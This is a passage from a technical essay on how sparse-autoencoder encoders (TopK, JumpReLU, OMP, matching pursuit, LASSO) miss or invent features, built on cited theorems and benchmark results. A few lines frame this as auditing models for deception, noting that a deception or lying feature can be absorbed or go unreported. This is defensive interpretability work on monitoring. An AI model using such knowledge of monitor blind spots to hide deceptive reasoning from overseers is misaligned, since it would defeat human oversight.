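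For a random dictionary the size of the synthetic benchmark, with 34 features active at equal strength, the formulas give about 2,600 dimensions for thresholding and 700 for the LASSO. The benchmark has 768. If one feature has strength 0.4 and the others 1, MAR drops to 0.16. The LASSO figure stays at 700, but the figure for thresholding rises to about 16,000, almost as many as there are atoms. The thresholding formula is a sufficient condition, so thresholding could succeed with fewer dimensions. In simulations with 100 atoms, however, the formula matched the point where the success rate fell below about 99.5%.

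Fletcher and colleagues conclude that at low noise the LASSO's main benefit is its ability to detect coefficients far below the average. With more noise the advantage shrinks. They also prove that every method fails, however slow, if the number of dimensions is below

2/(MAR · SNR) · k log(N − k) + k − 1

where SNR is the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. A slower encoder can therefore recover a weak feature hidden behind other features, but not one hidden in noise. In a real SAE this noise can be substantial, since it includes whatever the dictionary leaves out.

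*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) gives the most favourable result for thresholding. If the active features are chosen uniformly at random, one fixed cut-off on the scores finds the support with high probability, even when k grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions. But related features in text tend to appear together, and where their atoms also cluster, the interference adds up instead of cancelling.

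### A fixed number of places

TopK has another weakness that would remain even if all the atoms were at right angles. If 40 features are active and k is 32, the encoder drops the eight weakest. Strong, common features, such as those for a text's language or topic, take up places on nearly every token, which leaves fewer for weak features. If only 20 features are active, the encoder fills the other 12 places with atoms that score above zero only through interference or noise.

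When atoms overlap, a weak feature also has to score higher than thousands of inactive ones. In the earlier random dictionary example, with 33 features at strength 1 and one at 0.4, interference on an inactive atom is typically about 0.21, so about 440 of the 16,350 inactive atoms score above 0.4. A TopK encoder that uses the atoms themselves as its encoder weights would need a k of about 480 to report the weak feature on half of such activations, and more than nine in ten of the atoms it reported would be false alarms.

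BatchTopK lets an activation with many features use more atoms than average, but it still applies one threshold to all atoms. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK SAEs that are too sparse and not sparse enough at the same time, because a threshold that suits one atom is wrong for another. In its comparison on the open model Gemma-2-2b, JumpReLU thresholds varied more from atom to atom as the average number of active atoms rose. The paper takes this as support for the hypothesis that separate thresholds help JumpReLU handle less sparse codes. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2b.

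### What training can repair

A trained encoder can use reading vectors at right angles to the atoms they should ignore, as in the construction by Garg and colleagues. In activation A, this removes all the interference. Reading atom 1 with (1, 0, −0.314) and atom 3 with (0, 0, 1.048) gives the correct scores of 10, 1 and 0.

This works because the example has as many dimensions as atoms. In 768 dimensions, a nonzero reading vector can be at right angles to at most 767 linearly independent atoms, but the benchmark has 16,383 atoms besides the one being read. Choosing better weights can't reduce the interference much on average either. If the reading vectors are scaled so that each feature alone, at strength 1, gives its own atom a score of 1, then the table of every feature's effect on every atom's score is an N × N matrix with ones on the diagonal and rank at most d. The squared entries of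 such a matrix add up to at least N²/d. Subtracting the diagonal leaves an average squared interference per pair of at least the square of the Welch bound. For the benchmark's size, the root-mean-square interference is therefore at least 0.035, whatever the weights. Random atoms used as their own reading vectors already achieve 0.036.

Training can still shift interference onto pairs of features that rarely appear together, because reconstruction error falls most when features that often appear together do not interfere. This lowers average error but makes the encoder less reliable for an audit that looks for unusual combinations.

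Giving each atom its own threshold has similarly limited benefits. With the atoms as reading vectors, a threshold of 0.5 for atom 2 and 3.5 for atom 3 gives the right support for activation A. But the encoder would then miss atom 3 whenever it was active alone at strength 3, and falsely report it if atom 1 had strength 15, because the interference would be 4.5.

A bias can remove only the average interference. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) derives the bias that does this for independent, non-negative features. Suppose atom 1 is active at strength 10 on half of all inputs and adds 3 to atom 3's score each time. The average effect is 1.5, so the bias for atom 3 is −1.5. When atom 1 is active and atom 3 is not, the corrected score is still 1.5, which is a false alarm. When atom 3 is active alone at strength 1, the corrected score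 is −0.5, which is a miss.

Arpit and colleagues prove that a ReLU encoder with such biases recovers the code approximately, with high probability, if its unit-length weight vectors have low coherence. They measure accuracy by the absolute error averaged over all features, active or not. With 34 of 16,384 features active at strength 1, an encoder that output only zeros would have an average error of only 0.002, so such a guarantee could hold even if the encoder missed every rare feature.

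### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE whose one-pass encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU must get some codes wrong, whatever its weights and biases. Their theorem covers dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions and codes with up to k active features, where k is at least 2. It assumes enough dimensions for a slower method to recover every code.

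The proof compares the scores for single features with the scores for pairs. Suppose the encoder is exact and each feature is activated alone at strength 1. The resulting scores form an N × N table, with one row per feature and one column per atom. The diagonal entries must all be 1, since ReLU returns a positive score unchanged. The other entries must be zero or negative, so that ReLU sets them to zero.

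When features 1 and 2 are both active, their rows add because the map is linear. Atom 1's score becomes 1 plus the effect of feature 2 on atom 1, and it must equal 1, so that effect is zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so the table is the identity matrix, which has rank N. But the scores come from activations with only d numbers, so the table's rank is at most d. Since d is less than N, the assumption is false.

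The earlier example of three directions in a plane shows why k must be at least 2. ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active, but it cannot correct the error that interference causes when two are.

O'Neill and colleagues state the theorem for ReLU, but the argument about pairs also works for JumpReLU and TopK, because they too return an active atom's score unchanged. The theorem concerns exact coefficients, but an auditor often needs only the support. If an encoder finds the right atoms with the wrong strengths, a least-squares fit of those atoms to the activation can correct the strengths with little computation. For the support, the relevant limit is the one Garg and colleagues proved for fixed thresholds.

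The theorem also doesn't establish how large the errors are or how often they occur. It covers all k-sparse codes, including combinations that may never arise. O'Neill and colleagues stress this when they compare it with earlier results in which a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary finds the support of most randomly drawn codes. The results are compatible because an encoder can be right on nearly all inputs and wrong on a few. For example, if two features never appear together, the encoder can let them interfere negatively without causing errors, but an audit has to consider what happens if they later do appear together.

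### How large is the gap in experiments?

O'Neill and colleagues compared a ReLU SAE with an MLP encoder, which puts at least one hidden layer between the activation and the code, and with sparse coding, which solves for each code iteratively. Their synthetic data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between true and recovered features.

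The cleanest test of the architecture's limits trained the encoders directly on the true codes, which no auditor could do. The largest MLP reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. When the true dictionary was supplied but the codes were unknown, the MLP did nearly 10% better than the SAE encoder, and optimising each code separately, starting from the SAE's estimate, did best.

When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the rest. The SAE and the MLP performed similarly, and optimising the codes on the SAE's own dictionary barely helped. This suggests the learned dictionary also limited how well the codes could be recovered.

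In a larger run, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, 20 active at a time, and 500,000 training examples, the MLP's lead over the SAE grew slightly. This run repeated only the test with known codes, so it doesn't show how iterative methods or dictionary learning perform at that size. In another variation on the small experiment, some features were much more common and stronger than others. Sparse coding still did best when the dictionary was unknown, but by a smaller margin, and MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6.

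Adding a bias to the SAE made no statistically significant difference on any of the measures. This fits the argument that biases remove only average interference, though such small and symmetrical data may have contained little of it.

The synthetic comparison may overstate sparse coding's advantage. The paper describes the active strengths as draws from a standard normal distribution, so about half would be negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot return a negative coefficient. This restriction is a weaker explanation for the MLP's lead, because the MLP had it too. The features were also uncorrelated, and the number active was constant. Most importantly, O'Neill and colleagues left TopK and JumpReLU to future work, so the gaps they measured apply only to ReLU SAEs.

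They also trained three encoders on activations from GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. To test how interpretable the features were, they sampled 500 from each encoder. GPT-4o described each feature from the ten tokens that activated it most, and a second instance used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both misses and false alarms.

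The median F1 score was about 0.6 for the SAE and for iterative sparse coding, and 0.83 for the MLP. This counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder would find only unnatural features. It is weak evidence about sparse coding, because O'Neill and colleagues think their version was poorly trained. The F1 score measures how well a description predicts when the encoder reports a feature. An auditor most wants to know how often the encoder misses a feature that is present, and a highly predictable encoder can still miss half of those cases. The descriptions also came from each feature's strongest activations, where misses are least likely.

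### When two features explain the same evidence

One projection also cannot give the exact probability that a feature is present, which an auditor might accept in place of an exact coefficient. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that each feature is independently present or absent, and that the activation is the sum of the atoms present plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom is neither parallel nor at right angles to some other atom, no reading vector and bias produce a score that any function, threshold or otherwise, can convert into the exact probability of that feature for every activation.

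With two atoms, the reason is visible in the formula. Let L₁ and L₂ be the log-odds that each feature would have if the other were known to be absent, and let c be the dot product of the two atoms. The log-odds of feature 1 are then

L₁ + log((1 + exp(L₂ − c))/(1 + exp(L₂)))

When feature 2 is very unlikely, the second term is close to zero, and only movement along atom 1 changes the answer. When feature 2 is almost certain, the term is close to −c, which subtracts feature 2's full contribution. In between, movement along atom 2 also changes the answer. The direction that affects the answer therefore varies between activations, but a score based on one projection always responds to the same direction.

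Unlike the rank argument, this one applies even when atoms don't outnumber dimensions. It holds even for a dictionary like activation A's, where some reading vectors remove all interference. Those vectors are longer than the atoms, so they amplify noise. When two atoms have a cosine of 0.3, the noise grows by only 5%, but at a cosine of 0.9 it more than doubles. The best compromise between interference and noise depends on which other features are likely to be present, and a fixed vector cannot adjust to that.

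Vafaii and colleagues use a wet lawn to illustrate what one-pass encoders miss. Rain wets the lawn and the roof, a sprinkler wets only the lawn, and each has a prior probability of 10%. When the lawn is wet and the roof reading is ambiguous, the exact probability of each cause is 29%, but the best single-projection encoder they could fit gives 22% for rain and 14% for the sprinkler. When the roof is clearly wet, rain explains the wet lawn and the sprinkler's exact probability drops to 3%, but the encoder still gives it 6%. A monitor with an alert threshold of 20% would therefore miss the sprinkler in the ambiguous case, though with a threshold of 50% the encoder's errors wouldn't change the alerts.

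The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, and BatchTopK with its fixed threshold. It does not cover TopK, where an atom's selection depends on how its score compares with all the others. But this comparison is crude. TopK selects atom 3 over atom 2 in activation A because it does not check whether atom 1 already explains atom 3's score.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the atoms overlap. Vafaii and colleagues varied the overlap by placing the benchmark's 16,384 features in fewer and fewer dimensions, and trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on each version. The table gives the average MCC between learned and true atoms over three runs. Matching pursuit is a greedy encoder, a simpler relative of OMP.

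| Encoder | 768 dimensions | 512 | 384 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

At the benchmark's usual size, JumpReLU and BatchTopK learned slightly better atoms than the greedy encoder, so a slower encoder is not always better. At 256 dimensions, both learned much worse atoms than the greedy encoder. The ReLU SAE's score hardly changed, but it was the lowest at the usual size. These scores measure dictionary quality, not the miss rate, but the two are connected because misread activations during training also lead to incorrect updates to the dictionary. At 256 dimensions, about 1,200 of the JumpReLU SAE's 4,096 atoms never became active on a million test examples, and replacing the encoder after training would not make those atoms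 represent the features they failed to learn.

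## When does greedy selection pick the wrong features?

A one-pass encoder fails on activation A because it scores every atom against the whole activation, including the part that a stronger feature already explains. Greedy methods subtract that part before they score the atoms again. The simplest is matching pursuit. It keeps a remainder, which starts out equal to the activation, and repeats three operations:

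1. Take the dot product of every atom with the remainder.
2. Select the atom whose dot product is largest in absolute value, and add the dot product to that atom's coefficient.
3. Multiply the atom by the dot product and subtract the result from the remainder.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects atoms by the same rule, but after each selection it recomputes the coefficients of all selected atoms by least squares. As Tropp (2004) explains in *Greed is Good*, the remainder left by this fit is at right angles to every selected atom, so OMP never selects the same atom twice. In matching pursuit, the remainder is only guaranteed to be at right angles to the latest atom, so the method may need to select earlier atoms again. Both methods score the whole dictionary at every step, so k steps take roughly k times as much computation as a one-pass encoder, plus the refits for OMP.

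On activation A, the first scores are 10, 1 and 3, just as for a TopK encoder. OMP selects atom 1 at strength 10, which leaves a remainder of (0, 1, 0). The new scores are 0, 1 and 0, because atom 3's score came entirely from atom 1's contribution. OMP then selects atom 2 at its correct strength of 1, which leaves no remainder.

Matching pursuit gives the same answer here because atoms 1 and 2 are at right angles. The refit makes a difference when the active atoms overlap. Suppose two features are both active at strength 1 and their atoms have a cosine of 0.9. Each atom scores 1.9. Both methods select one of them at strength 1.9, and the other then scores only 0.19. If they select that atom next, OMP's refit corrects both strengths to 1, while matching pursuit reports 1.9 and 0.19. But the refit doesn't help the second atom get selected. Any inactive atom that scores above 0.19 on the remainder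 will be selected first.

### An atom that resembles two features at once

Greedy selection can also go wrong at the first step. Activation B has these atoms:

atom 1 = (1, 0, 0), atom 2 = (0, 1, 0), atom 3 = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529)

Atom 1 is active at strength 1 and atom 2 at strength 0.9, so x = (1, 0.9, 0). Atom 3 is inactive, but it overlaps both active atoms, so each adds to its score. The table shows OMP's steps on this activation.

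| Step | Scores of atoms 1, 2 and 3 | Atom selected | Coefficients after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.9, 1.14 | 3 | 0, 0, 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.22, 0 | 1 | 0.49, 0, 0.84 |
| 3 | 0, 0.39, 0 | 2 | 1, 0.9, 0 |

With a budget of two atoms, which is the correct number, OMP misses atom 2 and falsely reports atom 3. A third step adds atom 2, which makes the least-squares fit exact and reduces atom 3's coefficient to zero. Matching pursuit can only correct atom 3's coefficient by selecting that atom repeatedly, and it needs 25 steps to bring the coefficient below 0.1.

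The stopping rule therefore decides whether an auditor sees the right features. After two steps, about a fifth of the activation's squared length is still unexplained, so a rule that continues until the remainder is small would take a third step. In *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Tropp and Gilbert (2007) prove that if the dictionary is random, has at least 2k dimensions and there is no noise, a zero remainder after k steps means the code is correct with probability one. Learned dictionaries, however, leave part of most activations unexplained. If that part is usually about a fifth, the failure on activation B looks like an ordinary result.

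Tropp's exact recovery condition separates activation A from activation B. Each inactive atom has a best approximation as a weighted sum of the active atoms. If the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1 for every inactive atom, OMP selects only active atoms and recovers the code in k steps. In activation A, the best approximation of atom 3 uses weights of 0.3 and 0, for a total of 0.3. In activation B, the weights are 0.6 and 0.6, for a total of 1.2.

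The proof uses the fact that, without noise, the remainder is always a combination of active atoms. An inactive atom's score therefore depends only on the part of that atom that the active atoms can reproduce. The score is a weighted sum of the active atoms' scores, using the same weights that reproduce that part. If the absolute values of the weights sum to less than 1, the inactive atom's score must be smaller than the largest active score.

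Tropp also proves a converse. If k-sparse codes are unique but the condition fails for some support, OMP's first selection is wrong for some strengths on that support. OMP may still succeed for other strengths. If atom 1 of activation B stays at strength 1 and atom 2 has strength s, atom 3 scores 0.6 × (1 + s), which exceeds atom 1's score only when s is above 2/3. At s = 0.4, OMP selects atom 1, then atom 2, and stops. A TopK encoder that uses the atoms as its reading vectors fails for every s from 0 to 1, because atom 3 always outscores atom 2.

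In this example, OMP has trouble when the two features are similar in strength but succeeds when one is much weaker. That helps an audit looking for a weak feature beside a strong one. The trouble comes from atoms like atom 3. Training can produce them when two features often appear together, because an atom that points between the two can represent both with a single coefficient.

An auditor does not know the active atoms in advance and so cannot test the condition directly. Tropp offers a check that needs only the dictionary. Let μ₁(m) be the largest total overlap, in absolute value, between one atom and any m others. He calls it the cumulative coherence, and the exact recovery condition holds for every k-sparse code if

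μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1

In one of his examples, each atom overlaps strongly with only a few others. The new bound covers any number of active atoms in that case, where the ordinary coherence bound covers two. The new bound helps much less with random directions, because each one has many moderately close neighbours. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, it covers about three active features instead of two.

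Real activations are not exactly sparse, but Tropp bounds the reconstruction error for such signals. If μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, the error after k steps of OMP is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k atoms. That factor is about 14 for 34 atoms, so the bound is loose, and it does not guarantee that OMP selected the right atoms.

### One code or every code

As with the other methods, typical cases are much better than the worst case. Tropp and Gilbert fix a k-sparse code, draw a random dictionary independently of it, and prove that OMP recovers the code with probability above 1 − 2δ if

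d ≥ C · k · ln(N/δ)

The constant C is at most 20 and falls to about 4 when k is large. The proof uses a hypothetical run of OMP with only the active atoms. The residuals in that run do not depend on the inactive atoms, so each inactive atom is a random direction relative to them and is unlikely to outscore the active ones.

In their experiments, OMP needed fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. With 256 atoms in 100 dimensions, it recovered about 90% of codes with 16 active features and half of those with 20. It needed about 2k ln N dimensions to succeed 99% of the time. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit From Noisy Random Measurements* later proved that 2k log(N − k) dimensions are enough as the problem grows, provided that any noise becomes negligible relative to the signal. At the synthetic benchmark's size, that is about 660 dimensions, close to the figure for the LASSO and about a quarter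 of the figure for thresholding. All the active features in Tropp and Gilbert's experiments had strength 1, which they consider a hard case for OMP, and activation B shows why.

These results assume that the dictionary is independent of the code. An SAE breaks that assumption because it learns its atoms from the same kind of activations it later encodes. It is therefore much more likely than a random dictionary to contain an atom that lies between two common features.

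An auditor has one dictionary, fixed before the codes are seen, and it has to work for whatever code comes up. Tropp and Gilbert point out that basis pursuit has a provable advantage here. With high probability, one random dictionary lets basis pursuit recover every k-sparse code, while OMP fails on at least some. In 2008, Holger Rauhut showed that greedy methods cannot recover every k-sparse code from random measurements if the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors. Such failures may affect a tiny share of all codes, but a combination of features that causes one will cause it each time it appears.

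OMP can avoid this limit by taking more than k steps. *Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP* (Zhang, 2010) proves that OMP stably recovers every k-sparse code, even with noise, if the dictionary has the restricted isometry property at an order that is a constant multiple of k. Random dictionaries have this property with on the order of k log N dimensions. This is consistent with Rauhut's result because Zhang allows OMP several times k steps, so it can make mistakes and correct them. Typical codes need far fewer steps. *Sparse approximation and recovery by greedy algorithms* (Livshits and Temlyakov, 2014) shows that OMP recovers random k-sparse codes with high probability within k(1 + ε) steps.

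Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Sparse recovery conditions for Orthogonal Least Squares*, show that for certain dictionaries there are supports that OMP never recovers in exactly k steps, and the same can happen with convex minimisation.

In activation B the refit removes atom 3 completely because the fit is exact. With noise, a wrongly selected atom usually keeps a small coefficient, and later steps may add more atoms that fit only the noise. An auditor who lets OMP run longer will miss fewer features but will have to discard more false alarms, probably by setting a minimum coefficient, which can also remove a weak feature.

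### Training a dictionary with a greedy encoder

A dictionary can also be trained with a greedy encoder, so that it adapts to that encoder. The matching-pursuit SAE, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), runs matching pursuit with the decoder's atoms and has no encoder matrix. Training adjusts the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compares this SAE to a TopK SAE that selects its atoms one after another instead of all at once.

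Unlike OMP, the design does not refit earlier coefficients, and it selects the atom with the highest score rather than the highest absolute score. On activation B, these choices make the first mistake permanent. After three steps the coefficients are 0.32, 0.22 and 1.14, and every remaining score is zero or negative. The encoder cannot reduce atom 3's coefficient, so an absent feature stays in the code at more than three times the strength reported for either real one.

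Costa and colleagues base their argument for the design on the hierarchy of concepts. They cite evidence that models represent a general concept at right angles to its special cases, while special cases of the same concept can have overlapping directions. One-pass encoders favour dictionaries whose atoms are all nearly at right angles, because any overlap distorts their scores. A greedy encoder can work with similar atoms as long as it seldom needs two of them for the same activation.

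The test used 20 synthetic features in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents, and three of the parents had three children each. A child appeared only with its parent and never with a sibling. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned child atoms that pointed partly in the parent's direction, so the SAEs underestimated the parent whenever a child was present. Researchers call this feature absorption. In an audit, absorption could weaken the signal from a general deception feature when a more specific form of deception occurs.

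A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations from nested parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole. It sometimes avoided absorption but made sibling atoms point away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE exactly recovered both the atoms and the codes when sibling directions had a cosine of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the structure, and at 0.9 every method did badly.

The test favoured the greedy encoder. There were as many dimensions as features, so the atoms did not have to overlap. The matching-pursuit SAE could also continue until the remainder was below 0.05 or its selection stopped changing, while the other SAEs had to average 1.36 active atoms. That target encouraged merging a child with its parent more than the matching-pursuit SAE's stopping rule did.

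*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, compared five encoders on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digit images. Each SAE had 1,000 atoms and used ten per image. Costa and colleagues measured the cumulative coherence of the whole dictionary and of the atoms selected together. The matching-pursuit SAE had a more coherent dictionary than the ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but the atoms it selected for an image overlapped less. Among the one-pass encoders, ReLU had the highest coherence on both measures and TopK the lowest. The greedy encoder also tended to select atoms that looked like whole digits first, then add pen strokes.

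The selected atoms overlap little because subtracting one atom also removes most of the score of any similar atom. This helps when the similar atom is a false match, as in activation A, but hurts when both features are present, as with the two atoms at a cosine of 0.9. If a dictionary has similar atoms for lying and for withholding information, a greedy encoder may report only one of them in a transcript that contains both.

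In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues found the same coherence pattern in large image models and in a small language model trained on children's stories. On the image models, the matching-pursuit SAE also explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active atoms. Its error kept falling when they allowed more steps than in training, while a TopK SAE's error could rise. An auditor could therefore run extra steps on a suspicious transcript without retraining the SAE. Costa and colleagues do not claim that the design is better in general, and they warn that greedy selection is not guaranteed to find the best code overall and may be fragile under extreme noise.

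Matching pursuit can also build a dictionary without gradient training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) goes through a model's activations and adds to the dictionary those that the existing atoms approximate worst. This takes about 1% of the time and data an SAE needs, and it ran on Llama-3.1 405B with a single consumer graphics card, though it usually reconstructs activations less well than an SAE. The selection rule might suit rare features, because a single unusual activation can become an atom. But that atom contains everything else that was active on the same token, so it may not isolate the feature an auditor wants.

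### What happens when the true features are known

Reconstruction error and coherence don't measure misses or false alarms. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso created *SynthSAEBench* in February 2026 so that researchers could count both at a realistic scale.

The feature directions are random, then briefly adjusted to reduce their overlap. The most common features can appear on up to 40% of activations and the rarest on about one in 2,000. Each feature's average strength is between 4 and 5. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees with the same rules as in the smaller test. A child can appear only when its parent does, and never with a sibling. A child is also stronger when its parent is stronger. Mild random correlations link features beyond these trees.

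Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE: standard ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK, and matching pursuit. Each SAE had 4,096 atoms and trained on 200 million activations. The researchers varied L0, the average number of active atoms, from 15 to 45 and repeated every setting five times. They deliberately used fewer atoms than the data had features, because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has atoms.

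Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the atoms by MCC and by F1, which treats each atom as a detector for the true feature closest to it. F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that it catches. The Matryoshka SAE had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but it reconstructed activations poorly. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came between those two on reconstruction and on MCC and F1, and their results were hard to tell apart. The order stayed broadly the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies or the depth of the trees.

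The winner uses an ordinary one-pass encoder. It differs from BatchTopK in its training objective, which requires the first 128, the first 512 and the first 2,048 atoms to each reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages early atoms to represent general features and discourages absorption. On this benchmark, a better objective improved the features more than a more powerful encoder did.

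A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on the true labels to detect the 4,096 most common features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Each probe compares one dot product with a threshold, as a JumpReLU encoder does for each atom. One-pass detection is therefore good enough for common features here, and the SAEs fell short because they did not learn the right reading vectors and thresholds without labels.

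The probes also did much better than the earlier estimate of about four false alarms per active feature, which was for random atoms of equal importance. This is probably because some of the benchmark's features are much more common than others, so a reading vector can avoid the few hundred most common ones, which cause a large share of the interference. The result may not carry over to rare combinations.

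Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision for the SAEs, so a higher L0 suits an auditor who worries more about misses than false alarms. But recall here covers only features that some atom matches. With 4,096 atoms, at least 12,288 of the features have no atom of their own, and the averages don't count misses of those features.

### Why better reconstruction can mean worse features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed the same features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions and trained every SAE with an L0 of 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the one-pass SAEs explained less variance. Surprisingly, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance, even though its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it fits the overlap itself instead of learning the features.

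Three quarters of the features have no atom of their own, so their contributions act as noise. By a rough calculation, the closest of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.13 with any given direction, so selecting it removes about 1.7% of the noise's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.23 and the same step removes about 5%. A greedy encoder can repeat this at every step because it always selects the atom closest to what is left. Each of these selections adds a false alarm even though it improves the reconstruction.

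In the runs by Vafaii and colleagues, more overlap lowered the MCC of matching pursuit much less than that of JumpReLU or BatchTopK, so the drop in feature quality was not necessarily larger than for other encoders. The two sets of experiments do rule out using explained variance to choose between a greedy and a one-pass encoder. In Chanin's earlier experiments on the open model Gemma-2-2b, matching-pursuit SAEs likewise reconstructed activations well but did badly on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models, which makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of the synthetic data.

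Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its activations are sums of a few fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is much weaker evidence about real models, because real features may not be single directions and nobody knows how strongly they overlap or correlate.

The benchmark has two further gaps for audits. Its rarest feature appears about 100,000 times in 200 million training activations, whereas a feature present on one token in a million would appear 200 times. Its feature directions are also random, so sibling features overlap no more than unrelated ones, and the benchmark leaves out the structure that Costa and colleagues designed their SAE to handle.

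In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let each feature's strength vary more. F1 fell for every kind of SAE because weak appearances of a feature became hard to distinguish from interference. It fell even for the greedy encoder, although OMP has a theoretical advantage when strengths are unequal.

A better-trained greedy encoder might still do well. The version in the benchmark had no refit and always ran for a fixed number of steps, even when the remainder contained only noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out early stopping because it complicates training and earlier work had not shown a benefit. They also did not combine matching pursuit with the Matryoshka objective, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of greedy selection from that of the objective.

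The matching-pursuit SAE may also be handicapped by using the same weights to detect features and to reconstruct the input. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Anthropic's model Claude worked in a loop to improve SAEs on this benchmark. The resulting SAEs had high F1 scores, but their MCC remained well below 1, so atoms that were active at the right times still pointed in somewhat wrong directions. A one-pass SAE can detect features well despite imperfect atoms because its reading vectors are separate from them. In the matching-pursuit SAE, an atom that mixes several features is also a poor detector for any one of them, and such mixtures are hard to avoid when 4,096 atoms must represent 16,384 features. Training a greedy encoder with separate reading vectors, or with a dictionary large enough for all the features, would show how much of its low F1 comes from the shared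 weights.

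## When does convex inference lose or invent features?

OMP fails on activation B because it has to commit to one atom before it considers the others. Convex methods set all the coefficients together. Basis pursuit requires an exact fit, which on a real activation would have to explain the noise as well. The LASSO allows an inexact fit and minimises

½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and λ is the price per unit of that sum. As λ approaches zero, the LASSO turns into basis pursuit. The SAE training loss has no factor of ½, so the same λ counts for half as much there.

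A dictionary with a single atom shows why the penalty produces exact zeros. Let s be the atom's dot product with the activation, assumed positive. Raising the coefficient slightly above zero reduces the error term at rate s and increases the penalty at rate λ. If s is below λ, the coefficient stays at exactly zero. Otherwise it grows until the two rates are equal, which happens when the coefficient reaches s − λ. A penalty on the squared coefficient would not produce exact zeros, because the first small increase in the coefficient would add almost nothing to the penalty.

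In a large dictionary, too, every active atom at the LASSO solution has a dot product of size λ with the remainder x − Da, and no inactive atom has a larger one. Most of the LASSO's strengths and weaknesses follow from this rule.

### A ReLU encoder is one step of a longer calculation

For most dictionaries no simple formula gives the LASSO solution, so solvers approach it in steps. Iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats two operations:

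1. Add to each coefficient its atom's dot product with the current remainder, multiplied by a step size η.
2. Move each coefficient towards zero by ηλ, and set it to zero if it would cross over.

Because the problem is convex, the iteration is certain to reach the global optimum (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The usual guarantee requires the step size η to be at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.

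In 2009 Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that adds momentum by starting each step a little beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last change. Its guaranteed error after t steps shrinks like 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* points out that a coefficient can drop to zero at one step and become nonzero again at a later one. Plain OMP never removes an atom it has selected, but a refit can reduce the atom's coefficient to zero.

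At ISTA's first step, the remainder is the whole activation x, so with η = 1 and no negative coefficients, the step returns max(dᵢ · x − λ, 0) for each atom dᵢ. This is a ReLU encoder whose reading vectors are the atoms and whose biases are all −λ. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the other common encoders in the same way. Replacing the LASSO penalty with a fixed penalty of λ per active atom gives a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of √(2λ), and limiting the code to k active atoms gives TopK. One step only approximates the best code, so an SAE learns its own encoder weights and biases instead of taking them from the dictionary.

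Activation A, where a strong feature hides a weak one, shows how later steps correct the first. The overlaps are small enough for η = 1 to be safe. With λ = 0.5 and no negative coefficients, the first step gives (9.5, 0.5, 2.5), which includes a false alarm on atom 3. The second step removes the false alarm, because atom 1's coefficient of 9.5 accounts for most of atom 3's score, and gives (8.75, 0.5, 0). The third step gives the LASSO solution, (9.5, 0.5, 0).

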